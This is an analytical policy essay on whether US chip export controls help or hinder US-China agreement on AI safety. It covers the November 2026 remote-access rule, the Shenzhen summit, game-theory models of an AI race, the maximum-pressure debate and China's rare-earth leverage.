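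Little of this seems to have been ready by November. On the 10th, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said technical-level talks had taken place but he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. In a speech reported the next day, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how alerts would work.

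### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen summit

The closest thing to a test of whether the controls prevent cooperation came in November 2026, when Washington tightened them three days before the presidents met. The new rule restricted renting chips abroad, which several leading Chinese developers depend on. If such measures made Beijing unwilling to discuss AI, the meeting was an obvious opportunity to say so.

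The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who had set up the AI dialogue with He Lifeng, ran the Treasury, so Beijing could hardly have dismissed the rule as the work of officials with no part in the talks.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on the 17th, but only if the United States insisted "on going its own way", Global Times reported. The ministry also asked Washington to settle the dispute through consultation.

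The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI. It doesn't mention chips. Xi did say that the two countries should manage disagreements they cannot resolve immediately. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, a Bloomberg report, interprets this as a veiled reference to the new restrictions.

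American officials reported more than the Chinese account did. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first talks about "any military decisions" but later about not launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

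The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had usually argued that regulation would help China win. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He also said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

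On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November and now runs until 27 January 2027. Beijing had imposed the ban because of American chip controls, so by extending the suspension it chose not to use a readily available way to retaliate.

### Why Beijing held back

The presidents still discussed AI after a major tightening of the controls, and the American side reported more agreement afterwards than before. But Beijing had several reasons to stay calm that had little to do with AI safety.

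The most important reason is probably the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. Ending the suspension of China's ban on critical mineral exports would have endangered it. Earlier in November, China had also extended other parts of the truce by two months, so the two-month extension on the 24th, which added no new concessions, may simply have completed an existing plan. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, noted how short the extension was. She told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still requires licences for these exports and forbids them for American military use.

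Beijing also has reason to protect Xi's relationship with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option", because others in the administration were behind the latest restrictions and could add more. William Yang of the International Crisis Group thinks the Democrats, who have just won the midterm elections, will press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January. If Beijing shares these views, it cooperated in November partly to prevent further controls, and might cooperate less if it decides that more are coming anyway.

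Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November is a smaller complication. He had resigned a few days earlier over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Trump helped secure his return. Because Huang opposes the controls, Beijing might have taken this as a friendly sign the day before it announced the extension.

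The rule had also barely begun to affect Chinese companies. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments until 18 January, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The truce ends on 10 January and the suspension on 27 January. Beijing can therefore wait to see how strictly BIS applies the rule and still retaliate in the new year.

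### What has happened since

The two governments have exchanged new trade measures since the extension. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the United States could double the tariff if trade talks collapse. On 30 November, Beijing imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, and within hours three US agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. The robot controls apply to all countries, and Beijing cited national security as the reason for them, so they may be unrelated to the chip rule.

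China's Commerce Ministry criticised the rule again on 1 December, accusing Washington of trying to suppress China's AI development and complaining about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, the ministry urged the United States to stop adding restrictions but did not name a countermeasure or threaten the AI dialogue.

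Trump and Xi will probably meet for the fourth time since May at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump confirmed in early December that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Another friendly conversation would add little to the evidence about the controls. A start date for the incident channel or a Chinese text confirming the agreement on military decisions would be more informative, because either would mean Beijing had taken a further step on AI safety with the new rule in force.

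### Do talks follow looser controls?

If the controls prevented talks, talks should have stalled after Washington tightened the controls and progressed after it loosened them. The table covers the main changes to the controls since 2023. It leaves out the first controls, from October 2022, because the two governments were not holding AI talks then.

| Date | Change to the controls | AI talks afterwards |
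|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tightened: sales of the H800 end | Presidents agree within a month to start talks, which take place in May 2024 |
| December 2024 | Tightened: high-bandwidth memory restricted | None before Biden leaves office |
| April 2025 | Tightened: H20 sales halted | None |
| July 2025 | Loosened: H20 sales allowed again | None |
| October 2025 | Loosened: expansion of the export list paused | Xi proposes cooperation on AI, but no talks follow for almost 11 months |
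| January 2026 | Loosened: H200 sales considered case by case | No signed document in May; first dialogue in September |
| November 2026 | Tightened: renting chips abroad restricted | Presidents discuss AI three days later; US officials report agreement on military use |

The talks progressed within a month of two of the four tightenings of the controls, but not within a month of any of the three loosenings. This doesn't show that tightening helps, because in both cases the presidents already had a meeting planned for soon afterwards.

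The summit calendar explains the timing of agreements on AI much better than the controls do. Four of the six meetings between the American and Chinese presidents since 2023 took place around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which is held every autumn. The agreement to start talks, the promise on nuclear weapons, the incident channel and the reported agreement on military decisions all came from meetings between the presidents. Their staffs prepare announcements for these meetings, and AI is a convenient subject because a general statement about human control is easier to agree on than chips or Taiwan.

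One successful summit proves little about whether the controls damage talks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks serious damage and no damage are equally likely, and expects talks to survive a new tightening 40% of the time if the controls do serious damage and 80% of the time if they do none. After seeing the talks survive once, this person should lower the probability of serious damage from 50% to 33%. But if the truce and the presidents' friendship made the talks likely to survive in either case, say 85% with serious damage and 95% with none, the probability should fall only to 47%.

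The best test would be a case where Washington tightened the controls when there was no truce to protect and the leaders were not on friendly terms. December 2024 and April 2025 come closest, and no AI talks followed either. But the first came at the end of a presidency and the second during a tariff war, which plausibly explains the lack of talks without the controls. The controls could still do more damage when relations are already bad, which may be when the two governments most need to talk.

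The table also can't include talks that never started. Because of the controls, Beijing may have offered less in Geneva or waited longer to meet again, and its diplomats would have had little reason to say so publicly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, explains the modest results differently. He said after the September summit that they might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to think it can catch up, and this competition complicates any talks about cooperation.

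### Talking and accepting limits

None of the commitments so far limits how capable a model either country may build, how much compute a developer may use, or how quickly it may move to the next model, so the cooperation that would slow dangerous AI development hasn't started.

The two governments would use the incident channel after something had gone wrong. It could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and if both made companies report serious incidents, developers might become somewhat more careful. But a company could report an incident and keep training the same model. Sharing good testing practices could also improve safety, but the governments have not promised to delay a model that fails a test.

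The promises on nuclear weapons and military decisions restrict how armed forces use AI. They could prevent a terrible mistake in a war, but a laboratory could comply with all of them and still build a system that nobody can control. They would also be hard to enforce. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how compliance with the newer promise would be monitored or what counts as a major military action.

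Trump's "joint guardrails" are the only item that might become a real limit, because nobody has defined them. Trump said both leaders want AI regulation, according to a Fox News report relayed by Mint. But he has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. Bessent said that the military agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Rubio said that each government would always act in its own interests.

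Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, which sounds more ambitious than Trump's position, but the official accounts of the two autumn summits contain no Chinese proposal to slow or cap development. The day before the September summit, Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries should start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. The AI texts the two governments published later that week included no verification.

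The talks could still make limits easier to agree on later. To run the incident channel, officials would have to define a serious incident, decide what information they can safely share, and appoint people who understand the technology. They would need much of the same preparation to enforce a limit on training. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones.

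But the talks don't show that Beijing would accept a limit on AI development while the controls are in force. Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit to the other, so Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to refuse one because of the controls.

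## Do the controls give Washington leverage for an agreement, or give Beijing a reason to refuse one?

If Washington proposed a limit on AI development that would bind both countries, the chip controls could make Beijing more willing to accept it, since a country that expects to lose a race has more to gain from calling it off. But the controls could also make Beijing less willing, because it would have to rely on the promises of a rival that had spent years holding it back. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what each government believes about the other.

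### When slowing down is worth the risk

Carlsmith describes a simple game between two countries that can either rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or go slowly. Each country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Carlsmith argues that an AI race may be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as people often think of it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each goes after the stag only if he trusts his partner. Similarly, each country would want to go slowly if its rival did and to rush if its rival rushed.

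Which game the two countries are playing depends partly on how much each cares who ends up in charge. Suppose Washington values a world that the United States leads at 1, one that the two countries share at 0.75, one that China leads at 0.2, and extinction at 0. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives an expected value.

| What happens | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value to Washington |
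|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries go slowly | 90% | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| The United States gets there first | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| China gets there first | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 |

With these values, the game is a stag hunt. Washington should go slowly if it knows that China will, because 0.675 is more than 0.5, but it should rush if it knows that China will rush, because 0.5 is far more than 0.08.

In practice Washington would have to guess. If *p* is the probability that China also goes slowly, and the United States wins whenever it rushes, slowing down is the better choice when

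0.675*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) > 0.5

which means that *p* has to be above about 0.71. So Washington should slow down only if it is at least 71% confident that Beijing will too.

The chip controls could lower this threshold. Suppose China agrees to slow down and then cheats, but has so few chips that the United States still has an even chance of getting there first. Slowing down while China cheats is then worth 0.29 to Washington, halfway between 0.5 and 0.08, and the confidence it needs falls to about 55%. The controls would then let Washington risk an agreement it would otherwise have to refuse.

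The result depends on the numbers assumed. If Washington thought that going slowly still carried a 40% risk of extinction, or gave a shared world a value of only 0.5, a joint slowdown would be worth 0.45, and Washington would rush even if it trusted China completely. It would also rush if it put the risk from rushing below about a third. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may not even want a world where everyone slows down.

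### The same choice in Beijing

Chinese officials can do the same calculation with the countries swapped. Suppose that without the controls, China would have a one-in-four chance of catching up after the United States cheated, because it could buy chips freely and build data centres quickly. Beijing would then need to be 64% confident that Washington would keep its word. If the controls take that chance away, Beijing would lose more if Washington cheated, so it would need to be 71% confident.

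The controls therefore reduce how much Washington needs to trust Beijing to accept an agreement, and increase how much Beijing needs to trust Washington. They can also change how much the two governments actually trust each other. The table starts with each government 65% confident in the other, then shows what happens if the controls change that confidence.

| Situation | Washington's confidence (and what it needs) | Beijing's confidence (and what it needs) | Who is willing to slow down |
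|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 65% (71%) | 65% (64%) | Only Beijing |
| Controls, same beliefs | 65% (55%) | 65% (71%) | Only Washington |
| Controls, and each side is more suspicious | 50% (55%) | 50% (71%) | Neither |
| Controls, and Beijing is reassured | 65% (55%) | 75% (71%) | Both |

Beijing might be reassured if it understood that Washington could withstand Chinese cheating, and so has less reason to rush out of fear. That makes an American promise to go slowly more believable. But Beijing might take the controls as proof that Washington means to win, and expect it to use any agreement to get further ahead. Chinese officials' public statements fit this second reading better. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a government that is certain its rival will cheat will rush, and the rival will then rush as well.

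If the two governments only had to coordinate, as in a stag hunt, they could probably do it by talking. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem. But a country that plans to cheat also wants its rival to slow down, so it will make the same promises as an honest one. Fearon shows that in this kind of bargaining, a statement doesn't change what the other side does if making it requires no sacrifice. To be believed, a government has to do something that a cheat would be unwilling to do.

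### Maximum pressure

The calculations so far assume that a country that rushes will win if its rival goes slowly or starts rushing too late. If both rush from the start, they can't both win, and the argument that the controls give Washington leverage is that Beijing should expect to lose.

Suppose the controls leave China with only a one-in-four chance of winning an open race, and no chance if it slows down while the United States rushes. If the United States rushes, rushing too is worth 0.185 to China, which is 0.105 more than slowing down and losing for certain. If the United States slows down, China gains 0.175 by slowing down too. China therefore needs to be only 38% confident that the United States will slow down, instead of 71%. If China had no chance of winning an open race either, it would lose nothing by slowing down and wouldn't need to trust the United States at all.

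But the controls also reduce China's chance of recovering if Washington cheats, which can cancel out the leverage. Suppose China, without the controls, would have an even chance of winning an open race and a one-in-four chance of winning after a betrayal. Beijing would need to be 38% confident that Washington would comply before it signed an agreement. If the controls lowered those chances to one in four and zero, Beijing would still need to be 38% confident. The controls give Washington leverage only if they hurt China's prospects in an open race more than its ability to recover from a betrayal.

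McGuire makes the most detailed case for leverage in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department before he led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council. In his view, Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He thinks it won't accept an effective agreement while it believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating.

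McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for a disaster that frightens Beijing into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers, by closing every loophole that lets China buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture advanced chips, while holding a narrow dialogue on safety. He expects that if Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, and felt threatened by American AI, it would value even modest limits on American capabilities. He also expects it to keep such an agreement, because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

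Others have proposed similar strategies. Carlsmith quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Amodei suggested in 2024 that a coalition of democracies could use AI to gain military superiority while sharing its benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

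McGuire estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. Adding even 10 months would be difficult. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it would require cutting Chinese developers to about an eighth of their compute. If it grows fourfold, they could keep about a third. Smuggled and rented chips made up just over half of China's compute at the end of 2025, so cutting off all of them would have added only about four to six and a half months.

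The lead could grow further if American companies keep adding compute faster than Chinese ones. McGuire makes this point in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, saying that China may not have enough compute for a frontier training run by 2027 or 2028 unless the United States supplies it. But he also says distillation works against the American lead, since better American models give Chinese developers better material to copy. An eighteen-month lead looks too optimistic for 2027, though it may be possible by the end of the decade if enforcement is very good.

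His plan also leaves unclear what Beijing would get for agreeing. He wants the dialogue to exclude export controls, so Beijing could not earn any relief from them. He says in the podcast that keeping as large a lead as possible should be lasting American policy. Under that policy, Washington would have little reason to accept even modest limits on its own AI, because they would shrink the lead.

### What arms control suggests

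McGuire's pessimism stems largely from China's attitude to arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire also says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he gives no examples. If Beijing sees a limit on AI as another form of arms control, it will suspect that the limit is meant to weaken China.

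McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He says the two countries' nuclear talks had produced nothing substantial until then. In 1963 they set up a direct communications line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He thinks the crisis made both countries' leaders feel personally responsible for preventing a catastrophe, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar reason to feel that way.

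This history doesn't support maximum pressure very well. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union both before and after the crisis, so this advantage can't explain why the two countries began to agree. The fright the crisis gave them both explains it better. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Ten years earlier, the Soviet government might well have refused the same limits because they would have kept it far behind.

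A close call with AI might frighten both governments in the same way, but McGuire rightly calls waiting for a disaster a gamble. He expects little agreement in the meantime, even on military uses of AI. He wrote that the 2024 promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons was probably "a class of one". American officials have since reported a broader promise about military decisions, which would be evidence against his view if Beijing confirmed it in writing.

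Sebastian Mallaby, who studies international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations, used a different nuclear precedent to challenge McGuire in the podcast. Mallaby had supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and his doubts grew after a visit to China. He argues that Washington had to choose between trying to keep powerful AI from China and working with China to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. By treating China as the enemy, he says, Washington gave up the chance of a joint system for controlling how the technology spreads.

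Mallaby bases his proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear power on condition that they didn't build a bomb. The United States and China would supply AI to other countries but jointly stop the release of dangerous open-weight models. He thinks they could enforce this because most other countries depend on American chips and data centres, and only China could hope to build a rival system. If only the United States restricted such models, people could still download Chinese ones.

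McGuire answered that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than having a large American lead, and that the Biden administration saw no chance of Beijing cooperating in good faith. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, he thinks limiting China's compute is currently the most direct way to limit those models. He also pointed out that China didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

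China's late entry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can support either view. It shows that a joint system may take decades to build. But the treaty mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, and it accepted China as one of five official nuclear powers because China had tested a bomb in 1964. When China joined, it agreed to limits on other countries that protected its own position. It might accept a similar arrangement for AI if it could join as one of the leading powers, but the controls are meant to keep it from becoming one.

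The two men agreed more about cooperation between rivals. McGuire said the United States quietly worked with Moscow on permissive action links, devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code. Both countries wanted to keep their weapons from thieves and rogue officers, even as they competed over almost everything else. So Washington could keep the chip controls and still share some safety techniques. But neither side had to give up weapons to use these devices, so the example is weak evidence of whether a rival would accept limits on its strength.

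Mallaby also found that researchers and company leaders in China were debating how to keep AI models aligned with human intentions, and that the country was much less monolithic than people in Washington assume. These findings make some cooperation more plausible, but they don't show that Beijing would have joined a non-proliferation system in 2022 if Washington had offered one instead of the controls. Nobody tested this at the time.

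### A lever that may be getting weaker

Threatening to withhold chips gives Washington leverage only as long as China needs American ones. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and developers can improve their models without more computing power. It also argues that putting AI to use quickly across the economy now matters more than having the best model. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on training compute, checks on who rents chips in the cloud, and restrictions on how people can use finished models.

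This description of the loopholes is fair, but it probably understates how much China still needs American chips. The DeepSeek model that Chatham House cites used compute efficiently, yet DeepSeek's founder has named the ban on advanced chips as his main problem. Chinese companies were also trying to buy about a million H200s in 2026. Washington's leverage is more likely to weaken in the 2030s, if China's own chip industry catches up. If Washington wants to trade the controls for an agreement, it therefore has some reason to do so before then.

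Chatham House's criticism of Washington's inconsistency is more damaging. To make concessions, Beijing has to believe that Washington will keep the controls if it refuses and loosen them if it agrees. Instead, Washington went back and forth on the H20 and then opened the way to the H200, without asking for anything on AI safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026, the week a much stricter rule took effect, Trump suggested on Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. If Beijing can expect better chips by waiting, it has less reason to sign an agreement to get them.

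Some supporters of the controls argue that they have already damaged relations with Beijing, so loosening them now would give away an advantage without restoring trust. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s suggests that trust returns slowly at best. But this argument depends on the controls staying as they are. Maximum pressure would mean a series of new restrictions, each of which would damage relations further. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thinks export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except possibly Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

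### Why a stronger America is harder to trust

Even if the controls worked as McGuire hopes, Beijing might refuse an agreement because of what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to a fight and still fail to reach one, because one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can enforce it.

The problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose one state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. Today the two might agree to split a disputed territory evenly. Next year the stronger state could demand about four-fifths, and the weaker one would gain little by fighting. Both can foresee this, so a promise to keep the even split has little credibility. Fearon points out that the weaker state may decide to fight now to avoid a peace on much worse terms, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

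This can happen even if neither state is greedy or dishonest. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, to give Germany and Austria-Hungary less reason to attack first. But the promise would not have been credible, because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way once Russia was stronger.

Maximum pressure would create the same problem on purpose, because it delays serious negotiations until the United States is far ahead and getting stronger. If Beijing accepted a limit at that point, it would be relying on the goodwill of a country it could no longer threaten. The United States could break the guarantee of non-interference that Aschenbrenner proposes and face no consequences.

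In the game, a joint slowdown is worth 0.675 to Beijing because it leads to a shared world order, if humanity survives. If the United States later took control, that order would be worth 0.2 to Beijing instead of 0.75, and the slowdown would be worth 0.18. If Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance of this, the slowdown is worth about 0.43, less than the 0.5 it could get by cheating while the United States went slowly. If it puts the chance above about 35%, Beijing does better by rushing even if it is sure that Washington will slow down now, so its stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

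States can often overcome a commitment problem by threatening to retaliate. If one country breaks a trade agreement, the other can break it too, and that prospect deters both from cheating. Fearon explains why this can fail with the example of two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the one who is shot can't retaliate. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence, arguing that a country which developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could hold that country to earlier agreements.

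How serious this problem is depends on how fast power shifts. The political science article *War as a Commitment Problem* finds that several kinds of commitment problem all involve large, rapid shifts in power. If AI improves gradually, Beijing would have time to notice an American breakout and respond. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a few months' lead could become overwhelming before anyone reacted.

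Being able to watch each other's preparations also helps. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports Debs and Monteiro's argument that if states could fully observe one another's military investments, they would deter a dangerous shift in power before it happened. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show which algorithms are running inside. As a bad precedent, Carlsmith mentions that the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, which had no effective inspection system, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years.

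The commitment problem also applies to what Beijing wants from Washington. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. According to Fearon, this may have led to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid. Advanced chips are like those islands because they make their owner stronger in the next negotiation. If Washington sold China a million chips in return for a promise on safety, it could not take them back if Beijing broke the promise. McGuire fears this, and it is a good reason not to lift the controls before there is an agreement.

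### China's leverage

China refined 91% of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 (The National, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, car makers ran short and stopped production at some plants (Jackson, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*, 2025).

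Beijing went much further that autumn. On 29 September, Washington had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October, China announced controls on more rare earths and on the technology for mining and refining them and for making magnets. Like the American chip rules, which apply to factories in Taiwan, these controls applied outside the country that issued them. They covered foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

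Three weeks later, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, each side agreed to postpone its new rule for a year, according to Ekonomim's Turkish report *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. Beijing had used its own export controls to delay an American one. It also kept the restrictions it had imposed in April, which Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) called one of Beijing's most valuable negotiating chips.

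Two weeks after the summit, Washington had already cut tariffs and paused several national security measures. Beijing had still not commented publicly on the easier export licences that the White House said Beijing had promised. NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks* concluded that control over rare earths had in effect given Beijing the upper hand since April.

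Rare earths create a timing problem for maximum pressure that McGuire's proposal doesn't address. Tighter chip controls would take years to produce an 18-month lead, and new sources of rare earths will also take years to develop, but China can stop factories within weeks by withholding its supply. Washington would have to maintain the policy despite shortages of parts for cars and weapons. Trump has already postponed one export control under less pressure than that.

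But China's leverage has limits. The truce delayed a new American rule but left the older ones in place, and Trump said soon afterwards that he still would not sell China Blackwell chips. According to The Business Times, the truce then rested on a tacit bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals. The remote-access rule of November 2026 strained that bargain, but Beijing still didn't cut off the minerals.

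Each government now thinks the other has broken its word. Earlier that month, Bessent had urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and a former senior American official told The National that some in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered". Beijing says the remote-access rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. Shipments of magnets are much easier to count than secret training runs, so an agreement to limit AI would probably cause more disputes about cheating.

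The two countries' ability to hurt each other could also make an agreement safer to sign. If Washington broke a limit on AI, Beijing could stop exporting magnets, and if Beijing broke it, Washington could cut off chips. As long as each can punish the other, they resemble trading partners who expect to keep doing business more than they resemble Fearon's gunslingers. China's leverage would partly solve the commitment problem that American strength creates. That leverage would last only until the United States found other suppliers or gained such a lead in AI that losing Chinese magnets no longer mattered.

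### When each side of the argument is right

The controls can give Washington leverage for a slowdown only if Washington wants one. A country that expects to lose the race has good reason to want it called off even if it doesn't think AI is dangerous, but a country that expects to win won't want that unless it fears what it is about to build. With the values used here, Washington would prefer a joint slowdown to certain victory only if it put the risk of extinction from rushing above about a third. Trump, who has called efforts to slow AI part of a conspiracy, evidently puts the risk much lower.

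Beijing also has to believe that it would lose. Chinese models were only about four to eight months behind for most of 2026, and even McGuire says China thinks it can close the gap. To change Beijing's mind, the controls would have to work much better than they have so far. Washington would also have to make clear that it would keep the controls if Beijing refused, and say what it would give up if Beijing agreed.

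For an agreement to work, the American lead has to be wide enough that China couldn't win by cheating, but narrow enough that China could still make the United States regret breaking its word. If AI improves steadily, both conditions might hold for several years. If AI research speeds up sharply, the lead could grow within months from one that Beijing expects to erase to one that makes American promises worthless, leaving very little time to negotiate.

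The critics are right if Beijing would have accepted some limit without the controls and now refuses because of them. That is most likely if Chinese leaders take the danger seriously but expect Washington to use any agreement against them. More pressure would then make them less willing to agree, because it would confirm their suspicion. But if Beijing would refuse every limit until it had caught up, the critics are wrong, and loosening the controls would help China catch up sooner with no guarantee that Beijing would then agree to anything.

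## Could controls and an agreement be made to work together?

Washington could keep some chip controls and still seek cooperation on safety. The main proposals for doing both differ most in what Beijing would have to do. The most modest is to leave the controls unchanged and discuss safety separately, while the most ambitious is for the United States and China to decide jointly who may own AI chips.

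### Talks that leave the controls alone

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) proposes regular meetings between technical experts from both governments. The experts would compare ways of testing models before release for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The agenda would exclude export controls and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models. Neither side would have to trade concessions.

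In 2024, the US and China promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted this for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate how and when to announce it.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because this serves its own security. Talks would help both improve their testing and show each what precautions the other takes. Without this information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety in order to win.

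Sheehan argues that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government won't make real progress on safety if it is acting only as a half-hearted concession. The argument is good for research and testing, which need people who care about the result. It is weaker for a limit on training runs, because a verified limit would slow a reluctant developer as much as a willing one.

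Nobody would check compliance in either version, since neither government would have promised anything. Sheehan thinks officials can often tell from a conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, though he accepts that this doesn't guarantee action. The lack of promises makes the talks hard to wreck, and the dialogue that began in September 2026 works roughly this way. But governments acting in their own interest will mostly choose precautions that slow them down only a little, and Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough.

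*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes adding some enforcement that doesn't involve chips. Independent auditors would test models for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, and American sites such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open-weight model only if it had passed. This would give Chinese developers who want American users a reason to take the tests, although people could still download untested models from Chinese sites.

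### Which safety methods are safe to share?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many safety methods also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it to respect freedom or to repeat Party ideology. Tests of a model's hacking ability can also help developers train it to hack. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, and these especially help developers who are short of chips.

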